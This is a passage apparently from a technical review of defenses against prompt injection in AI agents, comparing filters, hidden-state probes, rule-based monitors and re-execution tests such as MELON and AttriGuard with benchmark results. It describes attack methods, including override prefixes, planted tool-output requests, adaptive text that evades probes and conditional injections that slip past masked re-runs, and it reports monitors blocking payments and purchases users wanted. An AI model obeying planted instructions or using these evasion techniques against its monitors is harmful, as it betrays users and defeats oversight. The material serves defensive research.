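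Li, Yu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. The labels mark which texts are attacks but not what makes them attacks. If a word such as "ignore" is common in the attacks and rare in the harmless examples, the classifier can easily get the labels right by relying on that word, and training doesn't penalize it for doing so. Position can become a shortcut in the same way. The researchers also tested Llama 3 after training with StruQ, a method for making the model itself resist injections. Injections in the training data tended to come late in the prompt. When a prompt contained two harmless questions from a general-knowledge benchmark, the model refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time.

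A filter that relies on surface cues will also miss attacks that lack them. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this on InjecAgent, a benchmark of about 1,000 cases in which an agent receives one tool output with a planted request. The request either stands alone or follows a conspicuous sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. With no defense, a GPT-4o agent carried out 34.4% of the plain requests and 38.6% of the prefixed ones. With Prompt Guard 2, it carried out 33.8% and 0.1%, respectively.

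The filter stopped almost all attacks that included the extra sentence but almost none that left it out, although both versions asked for the same actions. An attacker who knew this could omit the sentence and lose very little.

### Using a language model to clean the text

A larger model may be able to judge a passage by its meaning instead of its words. Wang, Chen and colleagues built DataFilter on this idea. It is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter open model from Meta, that takes the user's request and the tool output and rewrites the output without the injected parts.

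The filter's training data comes from about 19,000 examples in Alpaca, a public collection of instructions paired with text. Each example appears once in its original form, which the filter must copy unchanged. It also appears in three attacked versions, with an instruction from another example inserted at the start, at the end or at a random point. The filter must return these versions without the inserted text. The attacks use three styles: a bare request, a request to disregard earlier instructions, and a fake answer followed by a new task.

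A filter that generates text can add content that wasn't in the original. Early versions of DataFilter deleted the injection and then made up a continuation of the document, so Wang, Chen and colleagues added training examples that break off abruptly to teach the model to stop where the real text stops. Rewriting an entire tool output in a structured format such as JSON sometimes broke the format, so their software now filters each field separately and then puts the structure back together.

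An early experiment shows why the user's request matters. A filter trained without it stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting every sentence that resembled an instruction, including harmless ones. For example, AgentDojo includes an email listing someone's tasks for the week, which an agent must read to answer questions about them.

With the user's request included, DataFilter kept the success rate of all four static attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o to 1.2% or less. Without a defense, the most effective of them succeeded 42.5% of the time. Clean utility fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. On InjecAgent, the plain requests that Prompt Guard 2 had missed succeeded only 2.0% of the time with the filter. DataFilter added roughly half a second and less than $0.0005 to each task. It performs poorly when the user's message is very long, so developers may have to give it a short version of the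 request. It also fails against a strong adaptive attack, as does every other filter in the paper.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model, without additional training, to check tool outputs for prompt injections. If the model finds one, it copies out the injected text. Software then finds that text in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it.

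On AgentDojo, with an agent running GPT-4.1 and no defense, at least one of four static attacks succeeded in 54.5% of cases. When PromptArmor used GPT-4.1 as the guard, none succeeded in any case. The guard flagged 0.56% of clean tool outputs and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. Apparently GPT-4.1 could reliably detect an attack when that was its only task, even though it often followed the same text when working as an agent.

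The guard has to be fairly capable. With GPT-3.5, 6.8% of the attacks still succeeded even after Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. Without the definition, GPT-3.5 missed 60% of contaminated outputs. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, flagged 63% of clean outputs. When allowed to reason first, it instead missed 76% of contaminated ones. The 32-billion-parameter model in the same family made almost no errors of either kind.

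These results probably overstate how well PromptArmor works, because all four attacks open with phrases that make them easy to recognize. The phrases either tell the model to disregard its instructions or imitate an important or official message. When Wang, Chen and colleagues tried PromptArmor on InjecAgent's plain requests, again with a GPT-4o agent and with GPT-4.1 as the guard, 11.2% of the attacks succeeded. They also found that PromptArmor cut clean utility on AgentDojo from 81.4% to 72.2% by removing harmless content. However, they were testing a competitor to their own filter, and they had to rebuild PromptArmor with their own prompt because its code was not public.

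The published error rates look rather different when applied to the earlier example, with 10 attacks among 10,000 tool outputs.

| Filter | Source of the error rates | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Meta's model card | About 10 | About 100 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Meta's model card | About 9 | About 100 |
| Protect AI | Protect AI | About 10 | About 930 |
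| Protect AI | Shi and colleagues | About 8 | About 2,840 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | Shi and colleagues | About 10 | About 56 |

The rates come from different tests, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the two Protect AI rows describe the same filter, which did far worse on AgentDojo's tool outputs than on the company's own test prompts. Anyone choosing a filter should therefore measure its false positive rate on the emails, pages and files their agent reads. Even PromptArmor, which has the best rates in the table, would raise five or six false alarms for each attack it caught.

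### OpenAI's case against relying on filters

Better models and better training data could fix many of these errors. OpenAI has a more basic objection to "AI firewalling," which places a classifier between the agent and the outside world. It says these systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks like its compliance-system email, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie. No classifier could have determined from that email's wording whether the compliance system was real.

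OpenAI models its remedy on the way companies manage customer service staff who can issue refunds. An employer expects some customers to lie and some of the lies to work, so it gives staff rules to follow and uses software that caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI wants agents to operate under similar limits, so that a successful deception does little damage. It provides no figures on how often firewalls miss such attacks, but the InjecAgent results also suggest that they do. Prompt Guard 2 missed nearly all of the InjecAgent requests, even though they were plain.

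One response is to give the filter more context. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, observe that most filters consider neither the user's request nor the surrounding text. Their detector judges one sentence at a time. An encoder φ converts the sentence *s* alone to numbers, then does the same for the user's request combined with the full tool output, once with the sentence (*z*) and once without it (*z*₋ₛ). The classifier receives φ(*s*) and the difference φ(*z*) − φ(*z*₋ₛ), which measures how much the sentence changes the encoding of the combined text. A request for a bank statement should stand out more in a recipe than in a letter from an accountant. In their tests, the detector beat rival defenses on utility, attack success rate or both.

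Giving a filter the user's request provides some of the context it needs. If the user asked for a summary, the filter has good reason to remove a request for payment. But the user's request doesn't establish whether an account number is genuine or a compliance system exists, so even a filter that interpreted text perfectly would sometimes need outside records.

### What a cheap filter is still good for

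The argument for filters is that they are inexpensive and convenient. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 takes 92 milliseconds per input, and the smaller one takes 19. According to the model card for Meta's first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, developers can run or retrain the model without specialized hardware. A filter also works with any agent, including one built on a commercial model whose internals the developer can't change. Developers who use cheaper models have the most to gain from a filter. Liu and colleagues say that the most advanced models are getting better at recognizing injections, but that their cost will push many developers toward cheaper models that remain vulnerable.

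Crude attacks are also common. Nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were the blunt kind that filters handle best. A filter that stops these is useful, but it is not reliable protection against a determined attacker. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard stopped every static attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could revise them.

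OpenAI's position allows this. The company objects to defenses that rely only on filtering, and a developer who has already limited what a hijacked agent can do may reasonably add a filter to reduce the number of attacks that succeed in hijacking it. Such a developer can also set a higher threshold, which would let a few more attacks through to the other defenses but spare the user many of the false alarms.

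## Detecting instructions whether or not they look malicious

An instruction detector ignores tone, so it should catch the plain requests that Prompt Guard 2 missed. Nearly every attack has to include a request (the forged invoice is an exception), and if a detector could reliably find them, attackers would gain little from polite wording.

Such a detector has to notice requests that blend in with ordinary text. It also has to be usable in an inbox where most requests are harmless. Researchers have made much more progress on the first problem than on the second.

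### Detecting instructions from a model's internal state

*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that an injected instruction works only if it changes how the model behaves. That change should show up in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

The detector runs Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a document, without the user's request, and takes two measurements from the 14th of the model's 32 layers. One is the hidden state at the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers that depends on the whole document. The other is a gradient, which measures how the layer's attention parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to reply "Sure" to the document. "Sure" is a natural reply to an instruction but an odd reply to an encyclopedia article, so the two should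 produce different gradients. A small neural network uses both measurements to decide whether the document contains an instruction.

The network needed only 200 training examples, of which 100 were ordinary Wikipedia articles and 100 were Wikipedia articles with an added instruction. The instructions came from a general collection and were not attacks. On other Wikipedia articles with instructions from the same collection, the detector was 99.6% accurate. On news articles with instructions from BIPIA, a benchmark of injection attacks, it was 96.9% accurate. Asking a language model whether a document contained a hidden instruction gave accuracies of 56% and 45% on the same two tests.

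Wen and colleagues also tried the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, and accuracy fell to 74% and 69%. This supports their idea that the detector picks up the model's reaction to an instruction, since a detector that relied on vocabulary alone would probably have worked about as well with the base model.

In a separate test, the detector used Llama to screen BIPIA documents for GPT-3.5-Turbo and cut the attack success rate from 33.6% to 0.12%. The method therefore needs full access to an open model, but not to the agent's own model. Calculating gradients makes it slower than a small classifier, and Wen and colleagues consider it best suited to checking documents in advance.

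The harmless documents in these tests were all encyclopedia and news articles, which rarely tell the reader to do anything. The results therefore show that the detector can find an instruction in a text that otherwise has none, but the tests didn't include manuals or emails, where ordinary instructions are common. Mistakes there would be serious, because the detector discards the whole document when it finds an instruction.

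Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, use the user's request as a point of comparison. Their software runs the model twice, first on the request alone and then on the request and the document together. Both times it adds a prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and it records the activations *h* at the last token before the model answers. The detector uses the difference:

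Δ = *h*(request + document) − *h*(request).

A document that only supplies information should leave the model's list of tasks unchanged. A document containing an instruction that the model would follow should add to the list, a change the researchers call task drift. A linear classifier learns to use Δ to distinguish the two cases.

The training injections were ordinary tasks, such as trivia questions, while the test set included jailbreaks and malicious instructions of kinds the classifier had never seen. The classifier's AUC was above 0.99 on all six models tested. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

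Abdelnabi and colleagues also make the clearest case for ignoring malice. They argue that an instruction's source is what matters, so a model that follows even a harmless instruction in a document has malfunctioned: "no data should ever be treated as executable." They compare this to a rule in some operating systems that a section of memory can be writable or executable but never both. They think trying to define an instruction would be too error-prone, so they measure how the model reacts to the text instead. For example, the detector was more likely to flag a question phrased as a direct instruction than the same question occurring naturally in a passage.

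This strict rule suits a search engine or an email summarizer, the applications Abdelnabi and colleagues have in mind. The user tasks in their dataset include answering questions, translating and summarizing, and none of them tells the model to follow instructions in the document. If a user tells an agent to do whatever an email asks, the agent is supposed to take on new tasks from it, so drift alone isn't a sign of attack. The method also needs activations from the model that does the work, which most developers who rent a commercial model can't get.

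### Shortcuts that make detectors look better than they are

Near-perfect scores may partly reflect how researchers build their tests. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes for agents that make several tool calls. Such a probe usually learns to separate moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked runs. But in AgentDojo, these moments also differ in position and length, because injections arrive at predictable points in a task and usually make the tool output longer. A simple classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and length, with no information from the model, achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

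Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on harmless cases that shared these incidental features. They also trained new probes with extra examples, including the same points in runs without an attack and harmless notices formatted like the attack. The table shows how often each kind of probe raised an alarm at its default threshold, as a median over six open models, from Qwen3-8B to Gemma-4-31B. For the "new applications" columns, they trained the probes on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested them on the other two.

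| What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? | Usual training, familiar applications | Extra examples, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | Extra examples, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack in plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| The same output without the attack | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| A harmless notice formatted like an attack | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
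| A harmless instruction to a person | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

With the usual training, the probes flagged most outputs at those moments, whether or not the outputs contained an attack. Training on the extra examples removed most of these false alarms. It also made the probes flag fewer harmless instructions, such as a request that people bring a laptop to a workshop, although no probe had been trained on harmless instructions.

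The drawback of this improvement was that the better probes flagged only 58% of attacks in plain text in new applications. These attacks lack the formatting that makes others conspicuous, so they are the most important ones for an instruction detector to catch. The low detection rate was partly due to the threshold. The better probes still ranked plain attacks above clean outputs more reliably than the usual probes did, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms.

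Kale and Vishwanath see a probe as a first filter that sends suspicious tool outputs to a slower second check, not as something that blocks them by itself. The probe can screen every output with little extra computation because it reuses calculations that the agent's model already makes. They report that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes using an alarm from the probe to make the agent begin its next reply with reasoning.

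Attention, a measure of how much weight a model gives each part of a text as it processes the rest, is a less dependable signal. Attention Tracker looks for injections that draw a model's attention away from the user's task. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested it on four benchmarks and found that the signal did not carry over reliably to agents. A classifier trained on the attention data did better, but only when its training data came from the setting where it would be used.

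Wen and colleagues argue that detectors like theirs are very hard to evade, because a text that leaves the model's state unchanged would also fail as an attack. An experiment in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) casts doubt on this. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless texts, a probe on one layer of Qwen3-4B caught every ordinary injection. An attacker with full access to the model then used an automated search to find extra text that lowered the probe's score. With that text added, the probe caught only 48% of the injections, and the model still followed them. An attack evidently has to change the model's state, but not necessarily in the way a particular probe measures.

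The same extra text hardly affected an early version of Protect AI's filter, which caught 62.5% of the injections before the text was added and 60% after. A probe and a text filter together may therefore be harder to evade than either alone, at least until an attacker optimizes against both.

### Comparing each sentence with its context

Liu and colleagues' context-aware detection needs no access to the agent's model. It represents each sentence *s* by joining two lists of 1,024 numbers. The first, φ(*s*), is the encoding of the sentence alone. The second, φ(*z*) − φ(*z*₋ₛ), is the change in the encoding of the combined user request and tool output when the sentence is included. A small neural network uses both lists to estimate the probability that the sentence is malicious, and the software deletes the sentence if that probability exceeds 0.5.

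To create training data, Liu and colleagues gave a language model examples from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel applications. The model wrote clean documents, user requests and malicious goals in separate steps, and software inserted each goal between two randomly chosen sentences. Every document appears with several user requests, which should discourage the network from judging the document alone.

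With a GPT-4o-mini agent on AgentDojo, the detector reduced the success rate of static attacks from 59.6% to 0.0%. For adaptive attacks, in which another model kept rewriting the injection to get past the defense, the rate fell from 52.5% to 8.0%. Clean utility fell from 65.8% to 57.6%. The training examples came from the same three applications, which gave the detector some advantage. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks and unfamiliar tools, the detector still limited the success rate to 3.5% for static attacks and 8.6% for adaptive attacks, but clean utility fell from 46.7% to 36.7%.

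Liu and colleagues also tested the detector with parts of its context removed. This made little difference on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, clean utility fell from 36.7% to 28.3% without the user's request and to 16.7% without the surrounding sentences. Adaptive attacks succeeded slightly less often in both cases because the detector deleted more text overall. The context therefore mainly helped the detector recognize which sentences to keep.

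All of these scores are for a detector that had never trained on evasive wording. Liu and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which adds attempts at evasion to the training data. In one version, they slightly altered the numbers representing each malicious sentence so as to make the detector's error larger, without checking whether any real sentence would produce those numbers. In the other, a language model rewrote each injection in seven styles while keeping its goal. A setting α controls how much these examples count:

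training loss = α × (loss on evasive examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on original examples).

The two versions performed similarly. These are the results on AgentDojo for the one that used rewritten text, again with GPT-4o-mini:

| α | Clean utility | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversarial training) | 57.6% | 8.0% |
| 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% |
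| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% |

A very small amount of adversarial training barely reduces clean utility, but stopping every adaptive attack lowers it by another 16 points. The agent would then finish about two tasks in five, compared with two in three with no defense, although Liu and colleagues call the 16-point drop modest. The best setting also depends on the application. In banking tasks, adversarial training prevented many attacks with almost no loss of utility, but in GitHub tasks it prevented few and reduced utility a lot.

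A detector that judges whole sentences also can't separate a request from useful information in the same sentence. Suppose a plumber's email gives the due date of an invoice and asks for a bank statement in one sentence. The detector can delete the sentence, which loses the due date, or keep it, which lets the request through. An attacker who can edit the text around an injection could exploit this. Liu and colleagues accept the limitation because judging whole sentences keeps the detector fast. In their tests, the detector added almost nothing to the agent's running time.

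### Written rules for harmless instructions

A trained classifier labels instructions as harmless or malicious without showing why. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model written rules for making that decision. After the agent chooses an action, such as a payment, the monitor examines the text that led to it.

First, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes the user's request, the text the agent retrieved and the chosen action. The monitor uses this model's attention to find the three passages, each about 210 tokens long, that seem to have influenced the action most. A second model, a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned for the job, then reads these passages along with a summary of the user's request, the action and the rules. It writes a short explanation, decides whether the passages contain an injection and, if they do, copies out the injected text.

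Ten rules describe what counts as an injection. Some cover familiar attacks, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Others apply whatever the tone, including a rule against any request for something beyond the user's task. For agents that use tools, Wang, Zou and colleagues add exceptions:

- An instruction is not an injection if it leads to an action that the user's task requires.
- Harmless instructions that the agent needs for the task are not injections.
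- Content from a source that the user named is harmless. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, Alice's instructions are not injections.
- Personal details such as a bank account number are not an injection unless the text tells the agent to misuse them. This exception applies only in the AgentDyn tests.

In 200 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1%, while clean utility fell from 73% to 71%. InjecAgent's plain requests succeeded 24% of the time against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B agent and 4% with the monitor. The exceptions seem to help a little. When GPT-4o-mini wrote sets of ten rules that described only injections, clean utility was 65% or 69%, depending on how it generated them. With five rules for injections and five for harmless text, clean utility was 71%. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time with any of these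 sets.

The monitor takes about 8 seconds per check on a data-center GPU, so Wang, Zou and colleagues recommend using it only before risky actions. They tested adaptive attacks only on a code-completion task, where the strongest attack succeeded 9% of the time.

Some of the exceptions would be dangerous if the monitor applied them literally. If the user had asked the agent to read Alice's email, an attacker who had broken into her account could have any instruction treated as harmless. A user who says "pay this invoice" has made a payment necessary, so the rules would permit an instruction to pay a forger's account. The low attack success rates on AgentDojo suggest that the monitor doesn't always apply the rules literally, but those attacks used a conspicuous template, and a subtle change to an account number would be a harder test.

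The monitor can also be too strict. In one AgentDyn case, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and the agent retrieved text that included an email from Alice. She asked for a replacement light bulb and gave a username and password so the user could pay through her account. The monitor flagged the email as an injection. Wang, Zou and colleagues count this as a false alarm because AgentDyn treats the email as benign, but they acknowledge that it looks suspicious and that nobody could be sure it was harmless without knowing whether to trust the sender.

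By the standard of authorization, the monitor was partly right, since the user had not asked the agent to buy a light bulb. But when the alarm went off, the agent was completing a routine step in buying the pencils, not trying to buy a bulb. The monitor's rules require it to report any injection it finds, even one the agent has ignored, and an alarm can halt the agent. A harmless email could therefore prevent a purchase the user wanted.

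### The choice between flagging everything and judging intent

These methods differ in how they treat harmless instructions. A detector can flag every instruction, but it will then also flag recipes, manuals and to-do lists. It can instead allow the instructions that the user's task requires, but then it has to infer what the user intended.

Better accuracy does not solve the first problem. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool outputs, of which 10 contain attacks and 3,000 contain harmless requests. A perfect instruction detector would flag 3,010 outputs, and only one in 301 of those would contain an attack. With the imperfect malice filter in the earlier example, one in twelve flagged outputs did. A second check of 8 seconds on each of the 3,010 outputs would take nearly seven hours in total.

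Flagging every instruction makes the most sense when the user has fully specified the task. An agent summarizing a recipe has no reason to follow any of its instructions, so the detector doesn't need to work out which ones are harmless. The detector should mark the instructions instead of deleting them, because a recipe summary that left out the steps would be useless. Similarly, someone who asks for a summary of a plumber's email wants to know that the plumber is asking for money.

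The other approach becomes necessary once the agent has to act on what it reads, and it gets harder as the user specifies less of the task.

| The text | The user's request | If the detector flags every instruction | What a detector that spares needed instructions must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | "Order the ingredients" | It flags the cooking steps, which the agent doesn't need to follow | Whether a recommended brand is part of the recipe or an advertisement |
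| A software manual | "Install this program" | It flags the commands that the agent needs | Which commands belong to the installation |
| A shared to-do list | "Do everything on this list" | It flags the whole list | Whether the user would have wanted each item |

The user's request narrows the choice considerably for the recipe. The manual is harder because an unnecessary download can look like part of the installation, and judging it requires knowing the software as well as what the user wants. The request is almost no help with the to-do list, which is an action-open task. A detector might still reject an item that seems very out of character for the user, but a modest payment to an unfamiliar supplier could be what the user wanted.

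Knowing who wrote the item would help in such cases. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of agent memory, tested two questions on 24 sets of memories that contained legitimate instructions. Asking generally about signs of injection flagged all 24, while asking whether the instructions came from someone other than the user flagged only 4. A classifier that reads only the text has to guess the source from the wording, which an attacker can imitate, but the software that fetched the text often records where it came from.

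## Testing whether content makes the model act

An attacker can word a request in many ways, but the request has to make the agent do something. Some defenses therefore ignore the wording, show the content to a model under controlled conditions, and observe what the model does. Detectors that read hidden states are based on similar reasoning but need access to a model's internals. A behavioral test can use a model's output alone, so it also suits agents built on commercial models.

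The main tests differ in what task, if any, they give the model along with the content. CheckTool gives the model the content alone, MELON adds a neutral task, and DataSentinel adds a task whose answer the defender already knows.

### Tool calls as a warning sign

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes CheckTool. When the agent retrieves the plumber's email, CheckTool first shows a model the email but not the user's request. If the model calls no tool, CheckTool passes the email to the agent unchanged. If the model calls the payment tool, CheckTool either withholds the email or has a model delete the words that led to the call.

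CheckTool reads only the email, so like any such defense, it can't distinguish a user who wants a summary from one who wants to pay. Deleting the request may spoil either task.

CheckTool is meant for long passages of text. For other tool outputs, Yu and colleagues use a parsing step called ParseData. When the agent decides to call a tool, a model lists the data the agent needs, the format of each item and any limits on its value. Once the tool returns its output, a model extracts the listed items and discards everything else. If the agent is looking up an email address, for instance, this removes the comments in the same contact record, along with any request in them. Parsing offers less protection when the agent needs a whole email, because any request in the email is extracted too.

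The table gives results on AgentDojo. The first figure in each cell is clean utility, and the second is the success rate of the strongest of three static attacks.

| Defense | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% / 26.5% | 49.5% / 22.2% | 83.5% / 29.8% |
| ParseData | 54.6% / 4.5% | 38.1% / 1.7% | 63.9% / 2.0% |
| CheckTool | 53.6% / 2.4% | 33.0% / 2.3% | 42.3% / 2.1% |
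| ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.5% / 0.5% | 28.9% / 0.0% | 45.4% / 0.1% |
| CheckTool, then ParseData | 44.3% / 0.3% | 27.8% / 0.2% | 37.1% / 0.0% |

The combinations stop almost every attack, but also a lot of ordinary work. Qwen3-32B, the best of the three models without a defense, completes less than half as many tasks when CheckTool runs first. Yu and colleagues found that models that reason more are better at parsing but worse at CheckTool, because they more often delete ordinary data that they mistake for something that triggers a tool.

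Yu and colleagues don't report the computational overhead. Their procedure implies two extra model calls to parse each tool output, one for CheckTool, and another whenever CheckTool has to clean the text. An agent that calls five tools would therefore need 15 to 20 extra model calls if it used both parsing and CheckTool.

### Running the agent a second time

MELON (Masked re-Execution and TooL comparisON) is designed to react only when the agent is about to comply with a request, whereas CheckTool reacts even if the agent would have ignored it. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reason that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's task, so replacing that task should change a legitimate action but leave a hijacked one much the same.

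The test works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call while working on the user's task, and MELON checks the call before the harness runs it.
2. In a second, "masked" run, the same model receives everything the tools have returned so far. A neutral task replaces the user's: summarize this content, and follow any instructions in it.
3. Software stores the tool calls from the masked run. It keeps those from earlier steps too, because a masked run has no user task to finish first and may reach the attacker's request sooner.
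4. If the proposed call closely resembles any stored call, MELON stops the agent.

To compare a proposed call *c* with a stored call *h*, the software writes each as a short description and uses an embedding model φ to convert it to a list of numbers. It then calculates

similarity = φ(*c*) · φ(*h*) / (|φ(*c*)| |φ(*h*)|),

and treats anything above 0.8 as a match. For an email, the description contains only the recipients, and for a payment it contains the recipient and the amount. Two emails to the same attacker will therefore match even if their subject lines differ. When Zhu and colleagues compared the model's full responses instead of only its tool calls, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.3%.

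These are their results on AgentDojo, with attack success averaged over four static attacks:

| Model | Clean utility, no defense | Clean utility, MELON | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 68.0% | 16.06% | 0.24% |
| o3-mini | 57.7% | 50.5% | 15.78% | 0.95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 63.9% | 28.50% | 1.27% |

MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls and the cost of using a commercial model, although the two runs can happen in parallel. It also ends the whole task when it finds a match. Under the strongest attack, the GPT-4o agent completed 32.9% of user tasks with MELON and 54.1% without it.

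### The plumber's invoice under MELON

The table follows the $180 invoice through MELON, assuming that the masked run carries out any request it finds and otherwise calls no tools.

| The user's request | The invoice | Real run | Masked run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize this email" | Asks for payment | Writes a summary | Pays $180 | The user gets the summary |
| "Summarize this email" | Asks for payment | Tries to pay $180 | Pays $180 | MELON stops the agent |
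| "Pay this invoice" | Asks for payment | Tries to pay $180 | Pays $180 | MELON stops the agent |
| "Pay this invoice" | Gives only an amount and an account | Tries to pay $180 | Writes a summary | The payment goes through |

MELON handles the first two cases well. It lets the agent write the summary, including that the plumber wants money, and intervenes only if the agent tries to pay. CheckTool would have reacted in both cases.

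In the third case, MELON blocks a payment that the user requested. This happened in the original tests, when a user asked the agent to pay a car-rental bill that ended with a request for a bank transfer. MELON raised nine such alarms on AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks with GPT-4o, a false positive rate of 9.3%. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine were real security risks, because the users had told the agent to follow unverified outside instructions.

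That is a fair description of another of the nine, in which the user asked for everything on an online to-do list to be done. It describes the bill payment less well, because paying a bill is only a param-open task and MELON's alarm doesn't depend on whether the account number is right. MELON would block payment to the plumber's real account if the invoice included the words "please pay," and allow payment to a forged account if the invoice left them out.

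Zhu and colleagues also derive a bound on false alarms for a version of MELON that averages the results of *n* different neutral tasks. If μ is the average similarity score for harmless actions and θ is the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²). With 100 neutral tasks, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, that is about 0.03%. However, the bound requires the masked runs to err independently and harmless actions to score below the threshold on average. The invoice would probably produce a match under most neutral tasks that let the model follow instructions, so adding more such tasks would not help. Using 100 neutral tasks would also take 100 extra model calls at every step.

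### A task with a known answer

Known-answer detection tests content before the agent reads it. The software tells a separate model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the retrieved content that follows. If the model's output doesn't contain the string, the content presumably made the model do a different task.

An ordinary model is not ideal for this, because it sometimes resists an injection that the agent's model would follow. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the detection model to be unusually easy to hijack. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, an automated search looks for injected text that hijacks the application's main model but still lets the detection model repeat the secret. In the second, the detection model trains on that text and on clean text to minimize

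β × (error in repeating the secret with clean text) − (error in repeating it with injected text).

The minus sign rewards the model for failing when an injection is present, and β sets how much weight clean text gets.

Liu, Jia and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the detection model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the main model. DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. Known-answer detection with an untrained Mistral-7B wrongly flagged up to 10% and missed up to 21%. These tests covered seven text tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, but no agents with tools, so the figures aren't comparable with MELON's.

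DataSentinel takes the least computation to run of the three methods. It needs one extra model call per text, which took 1.6 seconds on the researchers' hardware, compared with 15.3 seconds for the main model's work. Training took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

Liu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions may trigger DataSentinel. DataSentinel also did badly when the attacker's task was the same type as the user's. When both tasks were to judge whether a text was positive or negative, it missed 87% of attacks written to evade it. Such an attack can work without an instruction, by using data that leads the model to the wrong answer.

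### Weakening the content instead of hiding the task

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses MELON's test. Its second run keeps the user's task but weakens the commands in the content. A model rewrites structured data as ordinary sentences, changes "you should send the report" to a statement that the text recommends sending it, and tones down reasons that make an action seem necessary. If the agent still proposes a matching call, the call goes ahead. When two calls use the same tool but differ in their details, another model judges whether the proposed call fits the user's task.

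This should help with the third invoice case. The rewritten email would still contain the amount and account number, and the user's own request would still give the agent a reason to pay. On AgentDojo, AttriGuard stopped all static attacks on four models, with a clean utility loss of about 3% and roughly twice the token use. Adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. He and colleagues excluded 62 of 944 attack cases because the attack worked only through text or the user had let the content alone determine what to do, as with a to-do list.

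*AgentSentry* (2026) describes up to four kinds of replay, each combining either the real task or a masked one with either the original content or a cleaned version. *CausalArmor* (2026) instead removes one piece of the input at a time to measure how much each contributes to the agent's action, and turns on further defenses only when untrusted text contributes more than the user's request.

These methods all measure what influenced an action, not whether the user authorized it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with 24 pairs of cases. In one pair, the user asks for a transfer to Alice, and her account number comes either from the user or from a legitimate banking tool. The transfer is identical and authorized both times. Yet in all 24 pairs, a score modeled on *CausalArmor* indicated an attack more strongly when the detail came from the tool.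 On average, this harmless change moved the score further than changing the recipient to someone the user had not chosen.

AttriGuard had trouble with these cases too. It blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The unauthorized actions more often passed the first comparison and so never reached the stricter check. But in a separate test in which agents worked through 14 tasks with conflicting outside text, AttriGuard cut the rate of unauthorized outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. It can evidently stop many real attempts at hijacking, but a block is weak evidence that the user didn't want the action.

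### Requests that take effect only under the real task

A behavioral test assumes that content affects the model the same way in the test as in real use. A conditional injection can break this assumption, because MELON's masked run may never meet the condition, which would leave no stored call to match.

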